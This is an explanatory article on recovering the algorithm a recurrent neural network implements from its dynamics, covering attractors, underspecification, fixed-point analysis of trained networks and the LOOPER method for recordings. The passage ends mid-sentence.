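# Inferring the algorithm a recurrent neural network implements from its dynamics

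## What does a recurrent network's training accuracy leave undecided?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity from the previous step back into itself, so an early input can affect a late output. Engineers have used such networks for text, speech and other time series. Neuroscientists train them on tasks that they also give to animals, hoping to model how a brain circuit might do the same job. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are right, or nearly so, on a set of examples, but it doesn't directly constrain the steps that produce those outputs. Two networks can give the same right answers in training and reach them by different steps, and the difference may show only on inputs that the training set lacked or in trials that run longer than usual. To find out which steps a particular network takes, researchers therefore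 study its dynamics, meaning the rule by which its internal activity changes over time and the paths that this activity follows.

The simplest recurrent network in common use, which practitioners call a vanilla network, has the update rule

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t) is the hidden state, the list of activity values of all the network's internal units at that step. The matrix W holds the weights between internal units, U holds the weights from the inputs, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function tanh maps each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. A linear readout, y(t) = V h(t) + c, computes the output from weighted sums of the hidden state. All these weights stay the same from step to step. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, write the general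 case as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where F depends on the type of unit. In either form, the hidden state is the only thing the network carries forward. If two input histories lead to the same hidden state, no later output can depend on which of them occurred.

Two other designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and uses as a multiplier. In a GRU, the new state of a unit is (1 − z) times a newly computed candidate value plus z times the old value, so the unit mostly keeps its old value when the gate z is near 1 and mostly replaces it when z is near 0. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state, and has separate gates for how much of it to keep, how much to add and how much to pass on. Its full state consists of both lists. Gates make it easier for a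 network to hold information over many steps, but the concepts below apply to both gated and vanilla networks.

### States, trajectories and attractors

A network with 50 units has a hidden state of 50 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional state space. The point moves during a trial, and its path is called the trajectory. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained networks to sort short user requests by purpose and followed the trajectory for each sentence. Every word moves the point, and by the last word it has reached an outlying region of the space that corresponds to one type of request.

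If the input stays constant, the update rule alone determines where the hidden state goes next. A fixed point is a hidden state that the rule maps to itself. It is stable if nearby states move toward it, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they move away. At a saddle, states approach along some directions and leave along others. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A stable fixed point is the simplest example. A limit cycle is a closed loop in state space that the network repeats, and it is also an attractor if nearby states spiral onto it.

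A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. The network's state settles onto it much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a level gutter from either side, then stays wherever along the gutter it is. A line attractor can store a graded quantity because each position along the line can stand for a different value. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports line attractors in networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In each architecture, a numerical search found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a one-dimensional curve that lined up with the readout weights.

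Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a line attractor small enough to check by hand. Two units inhibit each other with weight −1, each receives a constant drive of 1, and negative totals count as zero:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither value negative is a fixed point. Near this line, the dynamics have a rate of −2 across it and 0 along it, so a displacement off the line decays quickly and a displacement along it persists. Small changes to the weights make the zero rate positive or negative. Weakening both inhibitory weights to −0.9 changes the rate along the line to −0.1. Only the fixed point in the middle remains, and any stored difference between the units fades, with about 90 per cent of it left after one unit of time and about 5 per cent after thirty. Strengthening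 the weights to −1.1 turns the middle point into a saddle, with stable fixed points at the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the graded memory slowly turns into a choice between two values.

Noise affects these structures differently. At a stable fixed point, the dynamics undo small disturbances, so noise has a lasting effect only if it pushes the state into another attractor's basin. On a line attractor, the dynamics correct noise that pushes the state off the line but not noise that moves it along the line. According to Khona and Fiete, for independent noise in N units and a K-dimensional attractor, the uncorrected part is about √(K/N) times the total noise, or 1% for a line in a network of 10,000 units. This part accumulates as drift, with a variance proportional to KT/N after time T. On a limit cycle, the uncorrected noise pushes the state forward or back along the loop, so the network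 keeps its rhythm but its timing error grows as √T.

### Function and algorithm

A network's function is its mapping from input sequences to outputs. Its algorithm is the set of steps that produces those outputs, including what it stores, discards and compares. Two networks can compute the same function by different algorithms. For example, to report whether a sequence of +1s and −1s adds up to more than zero, one network might keep a running total, while another might count the +1s and the −1s separately and subtract at the end.

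The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends these levels to people who study artificial networks. The physical level has to be kept separate from the procedure because networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm. For example, renumbering the units of a vanilla network and moving their weights with them may change every entry of the weight matrix W, but it doesn't change the computation. In a less trivial case, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that circuits for clock arithmetic that earlier analyses had taken to be different share one algorithm at a more abstract level. So whether two networks count as implementing the same algorithm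 depends in part on how coarsely one describes them.

### Why a finite training set fixes neither

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that a finite number of tests cannot settle what an unknown finite automaton is doing. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) sets out the result and its proof. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. The recorded transitions could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one whose remaining states the experiment never reached, so observation can put a lower bound on the number of states but not an upper bound.

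Moore's theorem concerns an observer who sees only inputs and outputs. It implies that training accuracy alone can't identify the algorithm a recurrent network implements. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the algorithm, because someone who has trained the network can also read its weights and its hidden state at every step.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyze a network small enough to show exactly what the training data leave undecided. It has two units, no input and no squashing function, so h(t) = W h(t−1). Its only training example starts at (1, 0) and must reach (0, 1) two steps later. The two steps together apply the matrix A = W². The example fixes the first column of A, which is where A sends (1, 0), but not the second, which is where A sends (0, 1), a start that never occurred in training.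 Some choices of the second column are ruled out because A would then have no real square root, but a large range remains. Two networks with perfect scores can therefore send (0, 1) to quite different states.

Even complete knowledge of A does not determine W, because a matrix of this kind has two or four real square roots if it has any. For example, the matrix A with rows (0, −4) and (1, 5) has one root with rows (2/3, −4/3) and (1/3, 7/3) and another with rows (−2, −4) and (1, 3). Starting from (1, 0), a network with the first root passes through (2/3, 1/3) and a network with the second passes through (−2, 1), but both then reach (0, 1). Because they share the same A, the two networks agree after two steps from every starting state, whether or not it was used in training. After a third step from (1, 0), the first network is at (−4/3, 7/3) and the second is at (−4, 3).

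This toy contains all three of the ways in which networks with equal training accuracy can differ, and each has counterparts in larger networks.

Two networks may give the same outputs for every input but use different mechanisms, as the two square roots do when observed only after the second step. No behavioural test can distinguish such networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports something close to this, in which networks with the same task and training objective implemented the same input-output relationship but reached structurally distinct internal solutions, depending on their initial weights. Biologists call this degeneracy. In a network of realistic size, one can test only a sample of the inputs, so the claim that two networks agree on every input is always an extrapolation.

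Two networks may also give the same answers on the training set but different answers on new inputs. One may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training set without performing the intended computation. For instance, a network meant to compare two vibration frequencies can pass its training while ignoring the first frequency on some trials. But a less usual solution can also do better on new inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for training networks one after another, penalising each for activity that a linear formula could predict from the activity of its predecessors. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in moving patterns of activity instead of at fixed points, and they sometimes did better than the standard solutions under difficult test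 conditions outside the training range.

Two networks' outputs may also agree until the trial runs longer or noise is added. The two-unit line attractor and its weakened copy are hard to tell apart after one unit of time but easy to tell apart after thirty. Ságodi and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks of 64 to 256 units that had to keep track of an angle, such as the direction an animal's head is pointing, while receiving turning signals. The networks typically did well over the 256 time steps of training. The states that represented the angle formed a ring, and the network's state drifted slowly along it when there was no input. In most networks the ring contained several separate stable fixed points. The remembered angle eventually drifts to one of them, and the average error is roughly inversely proportional to their number. If the ring is a limit cycle instead, the remembered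 angle never stops moving, and the error can reach half a turn. Networks with the same error at step 256 could therefore have very different errors later.

### Two neurons and one target

The main small experiment of Turner and colleagues also has two units and one training example, but it includes the squashing function and runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), with x(0) = (1, 0)

The term −x is a leak, so with all weights at zero the activity would shrink to about 0.00005 of its starting value by time 10. The task is for the state to be at the point (0, 1) at time T = 10. Training reduces the loss, which is half the squared distance between x(10) and that point. The loss does not depend on where the state goes before or after time 10. The only adjustable weights are the four entries of the matrix W. Turner and colleagues drew the starting weights at random between −1.5 and 1.5,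 trained the network with a standard gradient method, and did this 10,000 times.

They chose three of the results as representative. One network has a stable fixed point near the target, so the state arrives and stays. Another has a limit cycle that runs close to the target, so the state is there at time 10, moves on, and later returns. In the third, the weights first amplify the activity, and the trajectory passes through the target at time 10 before all activity eventually decays to zero. The three states are practically indistinguishable at time 10, but long afterwards the first is near (0, 1), the second is somewhere on its cycle, and the third is near zero. The networks could naturally be described as a memory, an oscillator and a delayed pulse, and the training score supports each description equally well.

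With only four weights, the network's solutions can be mapped. A flat two-dimensional slice through the three chosen networks accounts for 94 per cent of the variance among all the solutions, compared with 95 per cent for the best possible slice. Some solutions in this slice form a continuous band, while others lie on separate islands. The band crosses a bifurcation, where a small change in the weights changes the dynamics qualitatively, for example by creating or destroying an attractor. Gradually moving the weights along the band can therefore produce a different type of network while keeping the loss low throughout. Any path between the islands passes through weights that fail the task, and a network's random starting weights largely determine where it ends up.

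The solutions that networks learn also depend on the activation function of their units. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, no network ended in a limit cycle, and in some networks activity grew without bound after passing the target.

The same researchers also trained 400 networks on each of three larger tasks and found several types of solution in every task. These larger tasks are a useful check because the toy task, with one example and two neurons, is about as loosely constrained as a task can be, and one might reasonably expect a harder task to leave less room for different solutions.

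They count two solutions as different if the networks differ qualitatively in their neural activity on the training set or in their behaviour on trials that extrapolate beyond it. They chose these measures because an experimenter could in principle obtain both from an animal. The rule doesn't define "qualitatively", so the same two solutions can be judged alike or different. For example, a ring with four stable fixed points and a ring that is a limit cycle fail differently on long trials, so they are plausibly different solutions by the behavioural criterion. Ságodi and colleagues group them together as approximations of one ideal mechanism, a ring made up entirely of fixed points, because they behave alike over the durations that matter for the task. The two rings differ by a stricter mathematical standard, topological conjugacy, which treats two systems as equivalent only if a continuous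 relabelling of states turns one system's dynamics into the other's.

### Underspecification

Other machine learning models have this problem too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Testing on held-out examples, set aside at random before training, is the usual safeguard against a misleading training score, but those examples come from the same source as the training set and share its gaps.

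Their simplest illustration is itself a dynamical system, the standard epidemic model, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.2 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same early curve as a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. Two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting point. Turner and colleagues point out that the equivalent epidemic models form one connected family whose dynamics never change in kind, whereas their own two-neuron solutions include disconnected families and dynamics of different types.

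D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in much larger systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies scored within about a tenth of a percentage point of one another on the standard test, but those scores left it substantially unclear how each copy would do on images drawn from a different distribution. In a medical example, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, all about equally good on a British population. The predictors' performance on that population barely predicted their performance on a non-British one (rank correlation 0.135).

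D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. An example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. When the data are at fault, identically trained predictors should show the same defect. Under underspecification, the data fit both a good rule and a bad one, and retraining with a new seed may change which one the predictor learns. D'Amour and colleagues therefore detect the problem by retraining many times and comparing the results on a specially designed test. This works only if somebody has already thought of a test on which the predictors disagree. For a recurrent network, one can also look for such a test by searching the state space directly for fixed points, loops and places where trajectories join.

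## How do fixed points show what a recurrent network is computing?

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) described the now-standard way to search a trained network's state space for fixed points. The method needs the network's equations, so researchers who have only recordings of activity must first estimate the dynamics. Sussillo and Barak hypothesised that a network's stable and unstable fixed points, and the motion near them, would reveal much of how it performs its task. The dynamics of a thousand interacting units generally have no simple description, but near a fixed point they are approximately linear, and standard algebra gives the complete behaviour of a linear system.

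### Finding the points

The networks in that work run in continuous time and follow the two-neuron equation of Turner and colleagues with an input added:

dx/dt = F(x) = −x + W tanh(x) + B u

Here u is the input, B holds its weights, and F(x) is the velocity of the state at the point x. The speed function is half the squared length of this velocity:

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The quantity q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so one can find fixed points by minimising it. For a network that runs in discrete steps, the change in the hidden state over one step replaces the velocity.

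Simply running the network until it settles would find the stable fixed points, and running the equations backward would find those that are unstable in every direction. Neither would find saddles, because the state eventually leaves a saddle in both directions of time. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The network has stable fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the state moves away from the saddle to (1, ½). Minimising q from the same point leads to the saddle instead, because the minimisation follows the slope of q downhill rather than the network's dynamics.

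In a large network, q has many minima, so the search has to start from many states. Sussillo and Barak pick these states at random from the trajectories the network follows during its task, which concentrates the search where the computation happens. The search can still miss a fixed point if none of the starting states lies in the right region.

Some minima of q are not zero. In another of their examples,

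dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

there are two fixed points when a is negative and none when a is positive. For a small positive a, q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the speed is a/√2. With a = 0.01 the state there moves about 0.007 per unit of time, so a network whose trials lasted ten time units could use the place as a memory. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost. More generally, they call any state with a small enough q a slow point, and how small is enough is up to the analyst.

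### Stability and memory time

The next step is to compute the Jacobian matrix at each point found. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's velocity per small change in unit j's activity. For the network above, that entry is W_ij (1 − tanh²(x_j)), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. Multiplying a small displacement from a fixed point by the Jacobian gives the rate at which the displacement changes.

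A displacement from a fixed point along an eigenvector of the Jacobian grows or shrinks as e^(λt) without turning, where λ is the eigenvalue. Along that direction, the state returns to the fixed point if λ is negative, moves away if λ is positive, and stays about where it is if λ is near zero. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation at a rate given by their imaginary part. In the first two-variable example, the Jacobian at (0, 0) has rows (0, 1) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the point is a saddle. At (1, ½), both eigenvalues are −1, so that point is stable.

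In discrete time, each step multiplies the displacement by λ, so the dividing line lies at a magnitude of 1 instead of at zero. After t steps a fraction λ^t remains. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the memory time

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory time of 99.5 steps, after which about 37 per cent of the displacement is left. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps. One can compare these times with how long the task requires the network to remember its inputs. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* reports one direction with a memory time of about 1,000 words, two with about 100, and shorter times for the rest. The average review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, a direction with a memory time of 1,000 words still retains 84 per cent of the first word's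 effect, and one with a memory time of 100 retains 17 per cent.

### Three memory bits

In the 3-bit flip-flop task, a network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. The matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must be able to store any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, then searched for fixed points from 600 states on its trajectories, with the inputs set to zero.

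A search found 26 fixed points in the network, which stores three bits. Eight are stable and serve as the memories, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. States from a large region flow toward such a saddle and then leave along the unstable direction, and the side on which they leave determines which memory they reach. Twelve pairs of memories differ by one bit, and some of these pairs have more than one saddle between them. Someone designing such a memory by hand would not include the extra saddles. The other two fixed points have four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

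To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and gradually raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the starting memory, until the pulse was large enough to send it to the new memory.

This map supports the claim that the network stores one of eight discrete alternatives, and that a pulse changes which one is stored only if it pushes the state across a boundary. The claim also predicts how the network should respond to inputs unlike those in training. It should keep its bits through a gap between pulses much longer than any in training, whereas a network that held them as slowly fading activity would lose them. Two pulses that are each too weak to cross the boundary should have no effect if they come far apart, whereas a network that added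 up its inputs would switch.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues automated the step from map to diagram to see whether the same arrangement recurs across networks. They started each network 100 times slightly off every fixed point and recorded where it went. They used the results to build a graph in which the nodes are fixed points and the arrows give the probabilities of moving between them. The graph doesn't include inputs, so the reader still has to work out which pulse causes which change.

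A saddle is also only one point on the boundary between two memories. In a network of 1,000 units, the boundary has 999 dimensions, and whether a push changes the memory depends on how far away the boundary is in that direction. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a second neural network to compute a function that is zero on the boundary. For a 64-unit network that stores one bit, the predicted boundary agreed well with simulations. The smallest push that changed the memory was smaller than the push needed straight toward the other memory.

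### The constant input and the tolerance

Setting the input to zero makes sense for the flip-flop because the pulses are brief and the network holds its memories between them. It would be wrong for another of Sussillo and Barak's tasks, in which a 200-unit network had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. Each of the 51 input values defines a different dynamical system. When Sussillo and Barak held the input at the value for each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation. These points did not exist without the input. Each had two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency.

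The oscillations run far from these fixed points, where a linear approximation could fail, so Sussillo and Barak checked that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories. On this account, the input selects the frequency by changing how fast the state rotates around the fixed point. The output for an input value absent from training can therefore be predicted before running the network, by computing the eigenvalues at that input's fixed point.

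The choice of tolerance matters just as much. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two pulses, each of a random size between −1 and 1. With a very strict tolerance, the search found two fixed points, which cannot explain how the network stores graded values. With a looser tolerance of q = 0.0001, it found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the network can store one pulse along each dimension. A typical trial took about 30 seconds, and the state's drift along the sheet became clear only in simulations of 1,000 seconds. The sheet therefore explains the trained behaviour, while the two fixed points shape the network's behaviour over much longer delays.

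As a check, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, each taken from the nearest slow point. When a new pulse arrives, the network must store it and move the previous pulse into the older position. The linear version stored new pulses with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error for moving the previous pulse was 0.074, which means it was typically off by about 0.27 on values between −1 and 1. So the linear account describes how the network stores a new pulse considerably better than how it moves the previous one.

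### Selecting one of two inputs

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used the method on a task in which the correct answer to the same stimulus depends on context. They showed monkeys a cloud of coloured, moving dots and cued them to judge either the motion or the colour. They then trained a network on a version of the task, giving it two noisy streams of evidence, one for motion and one for colour, and a context input that indicates which stream is relevant. The network's output must end at +1 or −1, depending on which choice the relevant evidence favours. Both streams enter at full strength in both contexts, so the network itself has to prevent the irrelevant one from affecting the choice.

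Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points with the evidence switched off and the context input on. In each context they found a row of points that approximates a line attractor, with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each choice. At points along the row, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the others are strongly negative. The network state's position along the line represents the evidence so far. The two lines never exist at the same time, because changing the context input changes the dynamics.

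The lines explain how the network accumulates evidence but not how it selects it. A brief pulse of motion evidence initially moves the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The difference arises afterwards, while the state relaxes back to the line. A system of two variables is enough to show how this can work. Let p be the position along the line and r the displacement away from it. In the motion context, let

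dp/dt = r
dr/dt = −r

and in the colour context let

dp/dt = −r
dr/dt = −r

In both contexts r decays to zero. As it decays, its starting value is added to p in the motion context and subtracted from p in the colour context. Suppose a motion pulse changes (p, r) by (0.5, 0.5) and a colour pulse changes it by (0.5, −0.5). Both pulses initially move the state 0.5 along the line. In the motion context, the motion pulse ends up moving it by 1 and the colour pulse by 0, and in the colour context the reverse is true.

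In general, the lasting effect of an input pulse i is s · i, with suitable scaling, where s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. This is the Jacobian's left eigenvector for the eigenvalue near zero. The corresponding right eigenvector points along the line. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) also derive this formula in *A new theoretical framework jointly explains behavioral and neural variability across subjects*. In the example, s is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. In the trained network, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one all along the line.

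The selection-vector account predicts that a pulse of irrelevant evidence will move the network's state and that the network will then reverse the movement. If the network instead blocked irrelevant evidence at its input, the pulse would cause no movement. Mante and colleagues gave the network one-millisecond pulses and saw the reversal, and the linear approximation matched the full network's response well. The monkeys' prefrontal activity is also evidence against early blocking, at least for motion, because strong irrelevant motion displaced it more than medium-strength relevant motion did, while hardly affecting the choice. It is less clear that the monkeys use the network's mechanism. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted the monkeys' data equally well with two mechanisms,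 one of which has recurrent dynamics that change with context.

The fixed points a search finds also depend on the choice of constant input. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* reports a grid of fixed points for different stimulus conditions, instead of a line, in a network fitted to monkey behaviour and prefrontal recordings. Mante and colleagues searched with the evidence switched off, so their maps could not include a fixed point that exists only while a particular stimulus is on.

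The claim that a network accumulates evidence along a line can be tested separately from the claim about how it selects inputs. When Mante and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on strong evidence and without internal noise, it selected inputs in the same way but learned a saddle between two stable choices instead of a line. On a line, early and late evidence should count equally, and a pause in the stimulus should do no harm. Near a saddle, the state moves toward whichever choice the early evidence favours, so later evidence should count for less.

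### Counting words

The sentiment networks combine the same two elements, with words as inputs instead of pulses. Positive and negative words have opposite effects along the left eigenvector, neutral words have almost no effect, and the right eigenvector points along the line attractor. The implied algorithm is to count positive words and subtract negative ones. This algorithm alone would ignore word order and score "not bad" as negative.

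Some evidence suggests that the networks do slightly more than count. On Yelp reviews, a GRU scored 95.8 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for a simple classifier that ignores word order. On IMDB film reviews, however, the simple classifier beat all four recurrent designs. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* suggests that an undiscovered mechanism may handle negation.

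The linear approximation of these networks was off by about 10 per cent after one step. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that the search also gives no rule for which fixed point to use at a given state. They trained a recurrent network together with a linear approximation of it and a function that supplies a fixed point for every state. On the 3-bit flip-flop, the approximation could then follow whole trials with much less error. However, joint training also shapes the recurrent network, favouring dynamics that are easy to linearise, so the method doesn't directly explain an already trained network.

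### Activity away from the fixed points

Some networks solve their task while passing through states far from any fixed point. In the two-neuron delayed pulse, for example, the eigenvalues at the fixed point at zero describe the final decay but not the temporary amplification that takes the state to the target. Dabholkar and Barak give a simple system that rotates at a constant rate while its radius settles at either 1 or 3. It has two stable limit cycles, an unstable one between them and no fixed points. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated that the fixed points and the activity of a standard chaotic network model occupy separate shells of the state space.

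In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) fed random noise into vanilla networks of 50 to 200 units and trained them to produce symbol sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random among a few hidden states, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. Without input, every trained network settled at a single fixed point, although one might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state. With noise, the activity circulated along closed orbits, lingering in slow regions that each favoured a particular symbol and moving quickly between them.

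Linearising around the single fixed point explained little of this. Torre and colleagues instead started short, noisy simulations from many places in the state space and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed. They also computed the Jacobian there, although these places were not fixed points. In the slow regions the count was above 8 and nearly all directions were stable. Next came "kick zones", with counts between 2 and 8 and a few unstable directions, and then fast passages with counts below 2. Fresh noise made trajectories from the slow regions spread apart but hardly affected those in the fast passages.

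In the proposed algorithm, the network accumulates noise until it crosses a threshold, then moves to the next region almost deterministically. In a network emulating a two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the accumulation to two groups totaling about 70 units, and the start of each move to one of two sets of three units, which they call kick neurons. As expected under this algorithm, silencing the kick neurons stopped the switching even though the noise continued, and the state stayed trapped in its slow region. Cutting off the noise to the accumulating units had the same effect, while doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next region. The same interventions on other units left the switching intact.

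The number of slow regions doesn't always equal the number of hidden states. When Torre and colleagues used models with up to five hidden states arranged in a chain, the networks formed no extra slow regions for the additional states. Instead, the networks produced the intermediate symbol probabilities through the angle between the readout weights and the plane of the orbit.

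## How can a network's algorithm be recovered from recorded activity alone?

A fixed-point search can evaluate a network's equations at any state the analyst chooses, but a recording contains only the states the system visited. Brennan and Proekt (2020), in *LOOPER*, described a method that works from such recordings. Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy*, tested it on more kinds of data. LOOPER takes a table of activity values over time and returns a small set of trajectories and the places where they split and merge. Brennan and colleagues call this pattern of splits and merges the computational scaffold. Because the method doesn't use the equations, it applies to brains as well as to trained networks.

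### Why noise favours separate trajectories

LOOPER assumes that the system follows dx/dt = f(x, u) plus noise, where x is the state and u the input. Noise gradually erases small differences between states. Suppose a network remembers which of two stimuli it received by being in one of two places, one unit apart, and that noise displaces the state at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing corrects these displacements, two runs, one started from each place, will still be in their original order about 99 per cent of the time after 10 steps, but only 76 per cent after 100. If the dynamics also halve any displacement at each step, the standard deviation around each place levels off at about 0.12. The midpoint is then more than four standard deviations from either place, so the memory lasts far longer.

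Brennan and colleagues describe the danger with two terms, divergence and tangling. Divergence is the rate at which noise drives apart copies of the system that start in the same state. If it is low, the copies stay together and trace out a stable trajectory. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* defines tangling as the occurrence of similar states with very different derivatives. Where tangling is high, a small disturbance can put the state on a path that leads somewhere else. A system that has to store information should keep both low. Brennan and Proekt also use "tangled" in a different sense, for trajectories that noise mixes within a single bundle, which is harmless if the whole bundle is going the same way.

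A trajectory is stable if the dynamics shrink displacements in every direction except along it. On a two-dimensional sheet of parallel trajectories, the dynamics do not correct displacements from one trajectory to another. Brennan and Proekt simulated 50 runs from each of five starting points on such a sheet. Within a few steps, they could no longer tell the starting points apart with 95 per cent accuracy, the level monkeys reached on the memory task in the study. Making five of the trajectories stable would preserve the information, but the system would then consist of five separate one-dimensional trajectories. LOOPER's central approximation is based on this reasoning.

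Recordings from motor cortex give some support to the idea that neural trajectories have to be separate. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) compared a monkey's neural activity while it pedalled forward and backward. The two trajectories seem to cross when plotted in two dimensions, but a third dimension separates them. They also built a decoder that represents activity using previously observed trajectories, and it beat flexible machine-learning decoders in 37 of 42 comparisons. But the decoder interpolates between neighbouring trajectories, so its success doesn't show that they have to be separate.

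Line attractors are one exception, because they store graded values despite the drift that noise causes along them. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a brain signal that accumulates input with a time constant of more than 200 seconds. Low tangling is also not always desirable. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* points out that when a target appears, it should determine where the state goes next, even if tangling is briefly high as a result. LOOPER's premise is therefore most plausible for tasks that require the system to keep a few distinct alternatives apart for some time.

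### From a recording to transition probabilities

A recording may lack variables that affect what happens next. For example, a photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two photographs in quick succession do. LOOPER applies the same idea through delay embedding, which adds activity from several earlier moments to the activity at each moment and treats the longer list as the state. Takens' theorem implies that, with enough delayed measurements, the rebuilt space has the same topology as the original, so it should preserve the splits and merges.

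The delays can make it harder to tell when trajectories split or merge. For the monkey recordings, Brennan and colleagues used 11 delays of two time steps each, which covers about two seconds of the past. Two trajectories that have already merged may look separate for a while because the rebuilt states still include the period before they merged. Brennan and colleagues warn that the reconstruction distorts time and that only direct experiments could confirm exactly when a split or merge occurs. In a trained network the complete state is available, so delays are unnecessary in principle. They used none for a network without noise but did use them for the noisy networks.

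LOOPER then estimates how likely the system is to move from each recorded state to each other one. It adapts a technique called a diffusion map, which Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2008) analysed mathematically in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems*. An ordinary diffusion map gives each pair of data points x and y the weight exp(−|x − y|²/2ε), which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant points. Dividing each point's weights by their total gives a matrix of transition probabilities for a random walk among the data points. As the number of points grows and ε shrinks, the walk approaches a continuous process governed by a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probability of finding a noisy system in each place changes over time.

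These weights depend only on distance, so they contain no direction of travel. LOOPER adds one by centring the weights on the next observed state:

P(x_t → x) ∝ exp(−D(x_{t+1}, x)² / 2σ²)

x_t is the present state, x_{t+1} is the state that followed it in the recording, and x is any recorded state. D is a distance measure, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The most likely destination is x_{t+1}, but states near it are also likely, including states from other trials. The weight falls to 61 per cent of its maximum at a distance of σ and 14 per cent at 2σ, and LOOPER sets it to zero beyond 2σ.

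The distance takes account of both position and direction of movement:

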